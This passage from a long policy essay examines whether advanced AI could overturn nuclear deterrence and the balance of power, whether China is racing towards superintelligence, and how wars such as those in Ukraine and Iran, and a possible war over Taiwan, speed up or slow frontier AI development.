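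Some safety methods would also be hard to share. A technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could make it more useful to an army, so governments might keep their best work secret. Even if a method were shared, a developer who feared losing the race might leave it out if it delayed a project by six months. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) therefore treats the severity of the trade-off between safety and performance as one of three influences on how far rival states cut corners, along with their enmity and the gap in their knowledge. Rivals would be most likely to adopt the safety methods that delay their projects least.

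## Would advanced AI overturn the balance of power?

Supporters of a commanding lead and supporters of MAIM both think superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage. If they are wrong, a country that falls behind in AI can still defend itself, and its government has much less reason to race or attack a rival's data centres. Doubters think nuclear weapons will keep protecting any state that hides them well, however capable its rival's AI becomes.

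### Why nuclear weapons matter most

AI could bring a state dominance by several routes:

- It could automate research and make the economy grow much faster.
- It could design weapons that no rival can match.
- It could break into a rival's computers and disable its armed forces or essential services.
- It could help to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, or stop the rival from using them.

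Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, that growth, better weapons and cyberattacks would not let a state dominate a nuclear power unless they also removed the nuclear power's ability to retaliate. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's systems to superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on when a particular kind of AI arrives.

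A state with nuclear missiles can destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea's population is 7 per cent the size of America's and its economy is tiny, but its weapons make it very hard to invade. American superiority has not stopped North Korea's nuclear programme.

Faster growth is therefore less threatening than it sounds. Suppose two economies start equal, and AI makes one grow by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent. After ten years, the first is about ten times as large as the second. But the American economy is already far more than ten times the size of North Korea's, and the United States still cannot safely invade North Korea.

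Nuclear weapons do not protect a state in every dispute. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A state that led in AI might therefore prevail in disputes over which its rival would not risk nuclear war, but it could not count on this in a dispute over Taiwan, which matters a great deal to China. This would be a large advantage, but to gain a decisive one the state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, intercept them in flight or cut them off from their commanders.

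### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker has to find every nuclear weapon that could survive, tell the real ones from decoys, track them as they move, and hit them all before any can be launched. Submarines hide in the oceans, mobile launchers move by road, bombers can stay in the air, and some warheads lie in deep storage.

James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, writes in War on the Rocks (2022) that machine learning, combined with drones and the analysis of very large datasets, could extend surveillance over long distances and into dangerous places. If thousands of cheap sensors monitored the sea and AI combined their faint signals, submarines might no longer be able to hide.

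Fearon accepts that AI could improve an attacker's chances against forces arranged as they are today. But he doubts that it could ever make success reliable, because thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as planned. For example, if an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 63 per cent that at least one survives to retaliate.

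Nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so the attacker would not know whether the true chance of success against each launcher was 99 per cent or 90. AI might improve simulations of the attack, but they would still rest on assumptions that only a real attack could check. Fearon also draws on Edward Geist's argument that combining so much uncertain information may be impossible for any computer.

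The defender can make its missiles even harder to target by building decoys, moving launchers at random, or putting missile submarines in lakes where enemy submarine-hunters cannot follow, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China. If the defender chose each launcher's moves by coin toss, even a superintelligence could not predict them, because it would lack the detailed physical information needed to predict the toss. It could still see where the launcher went, so the defender would also need concealment.

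The argument is weaker for states with few weapons. An attacker with the same 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would have about a 90 per cent chance of destroying all ten launchers of a small nuclear power. AI could therefore endanger North Korea's deterrent long before it endangered Russia's. A 10 per cent chance of losing a city would still deter most leaders, but perhaps not one who believed that war was coming anyway.

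Fearon's countermeasures also take time, and a state overtaken within months might not finish them. The attacker would have to build its sensors and weapons too, which reduces this risk. Anything that delayed the decoys would probably also delay the drones that search for them. The danger is greatest if the attacker already has most of the equipment and lacks only the software to interpret the data.

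### Missile defence

A state that could not destroy all of a rival's weapons might try to shoot down the rest. By combining the two methods, it would be able to succeed without doing either perfectly. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, a first strike destroys 95 per cent of them, and the rival launches the remaining ten. If the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, its chance of stopping all ten is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. If AI raised the chance of stopping each warhead to 99 per cent, the chance of stopping all ten would rise to about 90 per cent.

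Fearon thinks real defences would not get close to this, because the rival chooses how to attack them. The rival can add decoys, use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or send weapons part of the way around the Earth in orbit. If it fears AI will take over the missiles in flight, it can program them beforehand and cut off all contact with them after launch.

A state can also avoid missile defences altogether. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans by itself. A more desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Fearon points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields, and that drug smugglers regularly get past border controls. He seems to doubt that AI would detect every such attempt.

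These replies are better reasons to expect the balance of power to survive than to expect peace. States that hid bombs in foreign cities and relied on missiles that nobody can recall would still deter each other, but accidents and unauthorised attacks would be more likely. Fearon acknowledges that restoring deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive. So even if he is right about the balance of power, states have a reason to slow any AI development that would push their rivals towards such measures.

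### Attacks on command systems

Missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch, so an attack on the computers and radios that carry the order could disable many of them at once. The earlier calculation about 100 separate launchers would then no longer apply. Such an attack would also need no new factories, which makes it the fastest route to a disarming strike.

The usual defence is air-gapping, which means keeping a computer physically disconnected from outside networks. Nuclear forces already do this to a large degree, and Fearon thinks they could do it much more thoroughly. Some messages must still travel by radio, particularly to submarines, and he suggests protecting them with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, goes further, saying in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*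 (2025) that AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. But air gaps have failed before. The Stuxnet worm reached Iranian centrifuges whose control computers had no internet connection, probably on a portable drive that someone plugged in.

Even a successful attack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored contact, and could not be sure how long it had. Leaders who feared such an attack might give some commanders, or even machines, authority to launch without further orders. That would make the attack less useful, but it would also make an accidental war more likely.

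Fearon offers no solution to an AI that could control the minds of officers or national leaders. He thinks nuclear weapons might then be among the smaller problems. He also objects to debates in which one side can give AI any imaginable ability, because no policy can protect against unlimited threats. He adds that if AI would bring godlike power, the sensible response would be to stop everyone from building it, since nobody could trust even their own government with it. This supports Katzke and Futerman's argument that believing AI would give a decisive advantage is a reason to oppose a race to build it.

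### A false belief could still cause a war

Leaders could believe that AI has made their nuclear weapons vulnerable when it has not. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts convened by RAND saw this danger. Better analysis of intelligence could convince a country that its nuclear forces were at risk, and it might take drastic steps in response.

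Suppose China wrongly concludes that American AI can track its submarines. It would no longer trust them to survive a first strike, so a false alarm might leave it only minutes to decide whether to fire. China would also have a reason to build more warheads and keep some ready to fire. American officials, who know they cannot track the submarines, might see the build-up as preparation for an attack and build up their own forces in response. The United States could not easily correct the mistake, because it would deny being able to track the submarines even if it could.

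Fearon doubts that such beliefs would lead many leaders to plan a nuclear attack in peacetime. He worries more about a serious crisis or the start of a war, when each side might fear that the other is about to strike. In the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson warns that a third party could use AI to spread false information and draw two nuclear powers into a war that neither wanted. The danger would be greatest if their weapons were already on high alert and their communications had broken down. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that today's AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their mistakes in judgement.

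There is little direct evidence for any of this. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that the case for AI undermining deterrence rests on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and war games that illustrate a point without testing it. Fearon's case that deterrence will survive is also untested, since nobody has tried to disarm a nuclear power, with or without AI. But the claim that one state could dominate the world needs more evidence than the claim that a false belief could cause a war, because domination would require AI to beat a determined defender almost every time, while a war would require only one government to be badly wrong once.

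Secure nuclear forces also create a danger called the stability–instability paradox, in which states that feel safe from nuclear attack may be more willing to fight smaller wars. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, also by Johnson, traces the idea to the 1950s, when the strategist B. H. Liddell Hart thought the hydrogen bomb would make limited wars more likely. A state that led in AI but could not safely invade China might still use its better drones in a fight over a disputed island. Such a fight would not overturn the balance of power unless it escalated.

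### Could a genius win conventional wars?

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers sometimes fight over places that neither will risk its cities for. AI could be much more useful in these wars. Fearon, for example, thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

Weisiger argues that even perfect planning has limits, because an enemy can make itself unpredictable. If a defender can guard only one of two roads and chooses by tossing a coin, even the best attacker will run into the defenders half the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a huge gamble, because French and British generals could have cut off the advancing army if they had understood the plan sooner. A superintelligent planner might have found the best gamble available, but it could not have made the outcome certain. Real AI systems may also have blind spots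 that an enemy could exploit.

AI's speed could matter more than its intelligence. Swarms of drones that react faster than people could overwhelm local defences, and constant surveillance could leave attackers' targets unable to hide. But soldiers adapt to new weapons, and in Ukraine both armies now jam drones and hang nets to catch them. Heavy fire also destroys equipment so quickly that even an army with excellent AI would be limited by how fast factories could replace its machines.

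This evidence comes from a war in which both sides innovate at roughly the same speed. If AI did the work of a million engineers for one army, the other might not adapt in time. But some countermeasures, such as hanging nets, are cheap and simple and don't require superintelligence.

A country also has to fund and build better weapons and train people to use them. Fearon expects each step to involve thousands of decisions by people who know different things and want different results, so a brilliant design would not settle those decisions. He thinks the most important military use of AI may be to make weapons production much more efficient, and success would depend more on a country's politics and organisations than on its AI.

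Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND compared the effects of AI on several parts of warfare. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, they think large numbers of cheap uncrewed machines will often become a better buy than a few excellent ones. AI will make targets easier to find, but armies can also use it to deceive enemy sensors. In cyberwar, AI may eventually help defenders more than attackers, although some attacks will always succeed. They advise the US military not to count on an "unassailable" advantage from having AI first. If quantity does become more important, the country with the most factories may gain more than the one with the best AI model.

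The war with Iran is an early test of AI against a weaker opponent. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed there even with AI's help. We can infer little about superintelligence from one war with today's AI, and Iran's survival may be due as much to the limits of bombing as to those of AI. But the war does support Weisiger's point that winning battles is often not enough. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger adds that people who suspect AI propaganda behind every friendly message may resist an occupier even more.

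### How long would a lead last?

The estimate in The Cipher Brief put the American lead in frontier models at two to three months in 2026. If that is roughly right, the United States would have to turn its lead into usable military power very quickly. Suppose an AI system designs a weapon that takes two years to build and deploy, and a rival's AI reaches the same design three months later. If both countries build at the same speed, the leader has the weapon to itself for only three months. If the rival learns of the design early, it also has almost two years to prepare a defence.

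A lead measured in months could become much more important during an intelligence explosion. If automated researchers worked ten times faster than today's researchers, three months of their progress would equal 30 months at the current pace. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive, so he could still be right even if the lead is now only months. But his argument also depends on the leader keeping its discoveries secret and building weapons nearly as fast as AI can design them.

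Secrecy may be hard to keep. Arbel and Tokson point out in Lawfare that AI knowledge leaks and spreads quickly. Competitors copy or steal methods, or train their own models on the outputs of better ones (distillation). They also object that a race needs a finish line, whereas military AI has no fixed endpoint. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight scenarios, including one in which AGI development spreads across many places and strengthens America's rivals, above all China.

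Comparing models also leaves out much of what makes a country strong. China installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, produces about half of its AI researchers, and builds more new electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. The United States has more advanced chips and far more private investment. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, whereas Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised a total of around $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing. American companies are therefore better placed to build a more capable model first, though China may have the advantage in deploying a good one in millions of machines.

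Matan Chorev of RAND expects the United States and China to find it harder than they hoped to turn AI into geopolitical dominance, because they will still depend on other countries for resources and markets. But according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, he also thinks the gap between them and emerging powers will grow, because no emerging power has the chips, money, talent and energy to build frontier AI. AI could therefore weaken other states relative to the two strongest without changing the balance between those two.

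### Is China in the race?

The case for hurrying assumes that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who concludes that people linked to the United States have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" this story. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him arguing that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies, some of which use the threat from China to win investment and avoid regulation.

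Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill requiring safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. Companies disagree about how to respond to the threat, however. Anthropic has wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has wanted looser ones.

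China's own plans put little emphasis on AGI. Its main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. Most importantly, the government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would need.

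Ó hÉigeartaigh is writing a paper on the same subject with the journalist who wrote the Transformer article, so the two sources are not independent. Public plans could also leave out a secret project, though the computing power for a large one would be hard to hide. And China's restraint may be partly due to limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on more computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less money. If they got more of both, the government's plans could change.

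There is also plenty of evidence that the Chinese state wants to be strong in AI. In 2017 it set a goal of becoming a world leader by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees a "barely controlled" race between two superpowers alongside the one between companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think both states invest so heavily because AI could greatly increase their power. But governments also invest heavily in electricity, so spending alone cannot show whether China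 wants a decisive advantage or a richer economy.

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and the public in the United States and China talked about DeepSeek after it released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed well with a small fraction of the computing power that its American rivals were thought to need. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips whose capabilities were reduced to comply with US export controls. American officials took R1's success as a sign that the controls had gaps and needed to be stronger. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua took it as proof that the controls had failed, and said that China was now in the lead. Many ordinary users were less excited. On the Chinese site Zhihu, engineers pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, and on Reddit people discussed Nvidia's share price.

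Liu and Widder conclude that talk of a race helps to create one. Governments use such talk to justify spending and restrictions, which each side then cites as evidence that the race is real. Their study examines what people said, so it cannot show what Chinese leaders plan to build. But it counts against the strongest version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, since Chinese state media also celebrated being ahead.

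The United States and China are competing over AI, but there is little public evidence that China's government is racing to build superintelligence. A mistaken belief in a race can lead people to take risks they would otherwise refuse. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several scientists on the Manhattan Project later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. The project went ahead with its first test despite a small perceived risk of igniting the atmosphere. Western observers have also overestimated Chinese AI. An American government that slowed down might be giving up less than it feared, provided that it kept watching for signs that Beijing had decided to race.

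## Does war speed up AI development or hold it back?

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of war speeding up a technology, because the United States needed only about three years to turn a recent discovery in physics into a bomb. A war could similarly bring AI developers money and urgency, but it could also destroy the data centres and chip factories they depend on. It could also lead armies to use far more AI without anyone improving the most capable systems.

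### Research in the Second World War

The Manhattan Project was one part of a much larger wartime research effort. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a US government agency, paid companies and universities to work on radar, penicillin and dozens of other projects. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied how this money affected American innovation after the war, using data on all the inventions OSRD funded.

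Gross and Sampat compared clusters, each made up of one field of technology in one part of the country, by how much wartime money they received. The better-funded clusters went on to produce more patents, and the effect lasted until at least the 1970s. High-tech employment and the number of new high-tech firms rose there too. Gross and Sampat think the effect lasted because researchers and companies attract others to the same place, and each round of growth helps produce the next.

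This is good evidence that wartime research can have effects for decades, but it doesn't show how much faster the whole country innovated. Suppose two towns each produced 100 patents a year before the war. Afterwards, the town with government money produces 140 and the other produces 90, because some of its engineers have moved away. Comparing the two towns would put the gain at 50 patents a year, but their combined output rose by only 30.

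The study also measures the effect of government spending, which does not require a war. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat argue that later governments can learn from OSRD, especially in a crisis, but they warn against generalising too far from the Second World War.

A war can speed up the research a government pays for while slowing down other work. The economic historian Alexander Field found that American manufacturing became less productive between 1941 and 1948. Factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made before, often without enough materials, and much of what they learned about making bombers was of little use after the war.

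### What Ukraine has changed

In Ukraine, war has mostly improved cheap drones. The country made about 2 million drones in 2024. In 2025 its defence ministry planned to buy around 4.5 million first-person-view drones alone, the small type that a pilot steers through a camera. Both armies jam the radio signals between pilot and drone, so designers keep changing their drones, often within weeks.

AI can help drones get around the jamming. The pilot picks a target, and software on the drone follows it for the last part of the flight, when the signal is most likely to fail. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of about seven.

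The war also produces data to train this software. By the end of 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that video confirmed almost 820,000 drone hits in 2025. Confirmed hits earn units points that they can exchange for equipment, which gives them a reason to send in the footage. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine would let its allies train their own AI on its combat data. This is an example of the process Kempkey and colleagues describe, in which an army tests military AI in a smaller war and others learn from it.

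Even Ukraine adopted this technology more slowly than the headlines suggested. Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, roughly 0.5 per cent of the drones it made that year. Software that worked in a demonstration still had to work in smoke and bad weather, on a chip cheap enough to lose along with the drone.

The war in Ukraine has probably done little to speed up frontier AI. A program that follows a tank has to be small enough to run on a drone, and it needs none of the abilities that would let an AI do AI research. Frontier developers train much larger and more general models in data centres, and millions of hours of tank footage would not help them much. Technology has mostly moved from civilian research to the military, with Ukrainian engineers adapting published image-recognition methods.

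### The Pentagon and the AI companies

The United States has tried to adopt frontier AI with the same urgency. In the January 2026 strategy that Quaranto criticised, Hegseth wanted the armed forces to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He thought moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. This order could bring AI into military use months earlier, but the companies would have released the same models anyway.

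Hegseth also wanted the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, refused to drop its bans on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to break the law and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate.

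On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military six months to replace them. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term the US government had previously kept for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

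The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and the military, which had come to depend on Claude, kept using it while trying to exclude its maker. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) cites reports that Claude helped assess intelligence and identify targets.

The dispute had little effect on the pace of AI development. Anthropic put its annual revenue at about $14 billion that month, so the contract was worth at most 1 or 2 per cent of a year's sales. The dispute mattered more for the limits that companies set on military use. A company that refuses a military use may lose the government's business to a competitor, and the pressure to give way is likely to be greater during a war.

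### Military money and commercial money

In 1940 the US government paid for relatively little research, so OSRD's money made a large difference. AI developers in 2026 already have large sums from private investors and from sales of other products. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to the Financial Times. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, less than 2 per cent of that total, and quadrupling the request would raise it to only about 7 per cent.

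The two figures measure slightly different things. The companies' total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. The Pentagon's includes the drones and boats that carry the software, but leaves out secret programmes and AI bought under other headings. The gap is so large that these differences hardly matter. Commercial competition and the hope of huge profits drive most frontier development, which would continue even if every current war ended.

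A war between great powers could change this. The American economy produces about $31 trillion a year, so if the government spent an extra 1 per cent of that on AI, it would add about $310 billion, or more than 40 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend. During the Second World War, military spending took well over a third of the economy. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so at first the government would mostly bid up prices or take chips that companies would otherwise have used, rather than increase the total supply of computing power.

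The threat of war may speed up frontier AI development more than war itself does, because a government that fears a rival can spend freely while its factories and trade routes are still safe. If so, fewer wars alone might not slow AI development.

### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. Fires broke out, the power failed, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Banking apps and business software stopped working across the region.

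Iran probably meant to hit the UAE sites. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* gives two reasons for thinking so: Iran had hit other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and its drones could easily hit something as large as a data centre. More attacks followed:

| Date in 2026 | Target | Attacker | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Iran | Amazon confirmed the damage |
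| 11 March | A Bank Sepah data centre in Tehran | United States or Israel | Accounts differ on who fired the missile |
| April | An Amazon site in Bahrain | Iran | Several outlets reported damage but gave different dates |
| 2 April | An Oracle data centre in Dubai | Iran | Iranian state media claimed the attack |
| 21 July | An Amazon site in Bahrain | Iran | Iran claimed to have destroyed it |

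The Bank Sepah site held salary data for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. Asia Society calls the attack on it a US-Israeli strike, while Georgia Tech says only that American or Israeli forces "apparently" fired the missile. When Iran announced the July attack, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported that nobody had independently verified it. Two weeks later, CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) counted the site among at least five data centres that Iran and the United States had attacked.

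Early in the war the Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. At the end of March it named 18 companies as possible targets. One was G42, the Emirati AI company leading the UAE's largest data centre project.

Iran justified the July attack by claiming that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon does hold US military contracts, but *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, a Cobb County Courier article by a Georgia Tech researcher, questions whether the military was using these particular sites. Iran may have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties with Washington. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a data centre serves the military, because one building can hold both a bank's records and an army's data. In a future war, a government could use this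 uncertainty to justify attacking almost any large data centre.

Amazon had designed its services to survive the loss of a data centre. It divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that are separate enough for one to take over if another fails. Such backups protect against independent accidents much better than against an enemy who attacks the backups too, and the attacks damaged several zones at once. Amazon conceded in a September update that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*).

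The sites were still mostly offline in mid-September. Amazon had given up on recovering data in Bahrain that customers had not already moved, and it was replacing damaged equipment in the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon offered no date for a recovery. Cheap drones had put expensive buildings out of use for more than six months. This supports one assumption behind MAIM, that data centres are easy to damage, but these were regional cloud sites, and there is no sign that their loss delayed any frontier model.

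### Building AI in the Gulf after the attacks

The war has had more effect on plans for future data centres. The UAE had intended to build a 5-gigawatt AI complex on a single 26-square-kilometre site near Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites six people familiar with the project, some of whom expect the government to replace the site with a network of data centres across the country. Officials have also considered air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 says work is going to plan.

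Spreading the UAE's data centres across more sites would make them harder to destroy but worse for training AI. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so they work best close together. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that each extra site would also need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. A scattered network could still answer users' questions well, because a single site can handle each request. The war could therefore leave the UAE with plenty of computing power but make it a worse place to build frontier models.

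Insurance adds to the cost. Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase of the complex, is a $30 billion project. If insurers put its chance of being destroyed at a hypothetical 0.1 per cent a year, the expected annual loss would be $30 million. At 2 per cent, it would be $600 million, and an insurer would charge more than that to make a profit. CNN reports that actual premiums have risen sharply and that some insurers no longer want to take on certain risks.

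OpenAI, one of the project's main partners, had not signed its lease at the Abu Dhabi complex by mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). A month earlier, it had leased a campus twice the planned size of the whole complex, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. A company with that choice can avoid a war zone without giving up its plans to grow.

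EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found in October that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz and shortages caused by the worldwide boom in data centres had each delayed some of it. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. Khazna, G42's data centre business, still expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to be ready by the end of 2026.

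These announcements may be too optimistic a guide, because companies tend to finish projects they have already paid for. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about new investment in the region. The full effect may not be visible for years, because any projects that went unapproved in 2026 would have taken that long to open.

The latest news is mixed too. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in early November that OpenAI had signed new agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies. On 30 November, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council threatened to attack American-linked data centres in the region if the United States resumed its strikes, according to *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026). He predicted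 the "greatest economic crisis of the century". That is hard to believe while most American computing power is beyond Iran's reach. *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) cites a forecast that the United States will have about half the world's data centre market by 2030.

So far, the war has made AI in the Gulf more expensive and probably moved some of it elsewhere, but it has not noticeably slowed frontier AI. Companies could avoid the fighting because they had several other places to build, but they have no alternative source for the most advanced chips.

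### A war over Taiwan

Most of the chips used to train frontier AI come from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations. They also estimated that electronics companies around the world would lose about $490 billion in revenue if Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped for a year, and that replacing the factories would take at least three years and $350 billion if they never reopened.

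A war could stop chip production in Taiwan even if no factory were hit. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and its chipmakers also need foreign chemicals, spare parts and software. A naval blockade could cut off shipments, and shipping companies might refuse to sail even if some routes stayed open.

The estimate is several years old. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which would reduce the damage. But the first Arizona-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, which Nvidia celebrated in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for the final step of packaging. Factories have also become more expensive, and far more of the economy now depends on AI chips, so a stoppage could cost more than estimated.

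A long interruption to chip production could greatly slow the growth of AI computing power. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and, in peace, chipmakers would add 100 units next year, 200 the year after and 400 in the third year, bringing the total to 800. If a war cut production to 10 units a year, the total after three years would be 130, which the world would have reached in less than four months of peace.

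AI would still improve during those three years, because developers can learn to do more with the chips they have. If training became three times more efficient each year, as the reader who replied to Delaney assumed, 130 units would do as much as 3,510 units do today. That is about 35 times the original capacity, compared with 216 times in peace. The wartime gain would probably be smaller, because developers need spare computing power to test new methods. A war over Taiwan would therefore slow frontier AI greatly but would be unlikely to stop it.

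A war over Taiwan could also change who is ahead in AI. American companies have more advanced chips than Chinese ones largely because they can buy from Taiwan, so they would have more to lose. Chinese developers get some of their chips from factories on the mainland, but those factories rely on foreign equipment, and a wider war could damage them too. If China captured Taiwan's factories intact, it would still struggle to run them without help from foreign suppliers and from engineers who might have fled.

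Of the ways war could affect AI, this is the most likely to cause a long delay. Researchers could use the time to work on alignment, but they would have fewer chips, and the two leading AI powers would be at war. Each government would have first claim on the remaining computing power and would probably put weapons and intelligence work ahead of safety research.

### Secrecy and military purposes

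War also affects what researchers work on, and this effect may outlast any change in speed. In their 2020 working paper, *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat found that wartime funding permanently shifted American innovation towards the technologies that OSRD had supported. If a war drew AI researchers into cyberattack, surveillance and autonomous weapons, many might stay in those fields after the war.

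Research done for military purposes can still be good for safety. OSRD's work on penicillin saved lives long after the war, and an army has good reasons to want AI that resists hackers and does what its commanders intend. But an AI that reliably obeys its commanders can still be dangerous to everyone else. Armed forces also have less reason to pay for research that would mostly benefit other countries.

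Governments at war keep more secrets. In a separate study, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross examined more than 11,000 patent applications that the US patent office ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also made it harder for inventors to sell their products and for others to build on their ideas. The affected companies moved away from those fields for years.

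Such secrecy slows progress in most technologies. In AI safety it could do more harm, because a method for controlling superintelligence only protects the world if every developer who needs it has it. American and Soviet officials could share some nuclear safety methods because their countries, though rivals, were at peace. American and Chinese scientists would find it much harder to share methods for controlling AI if their countries were at war, even if both governments were afraid of losing control of it.

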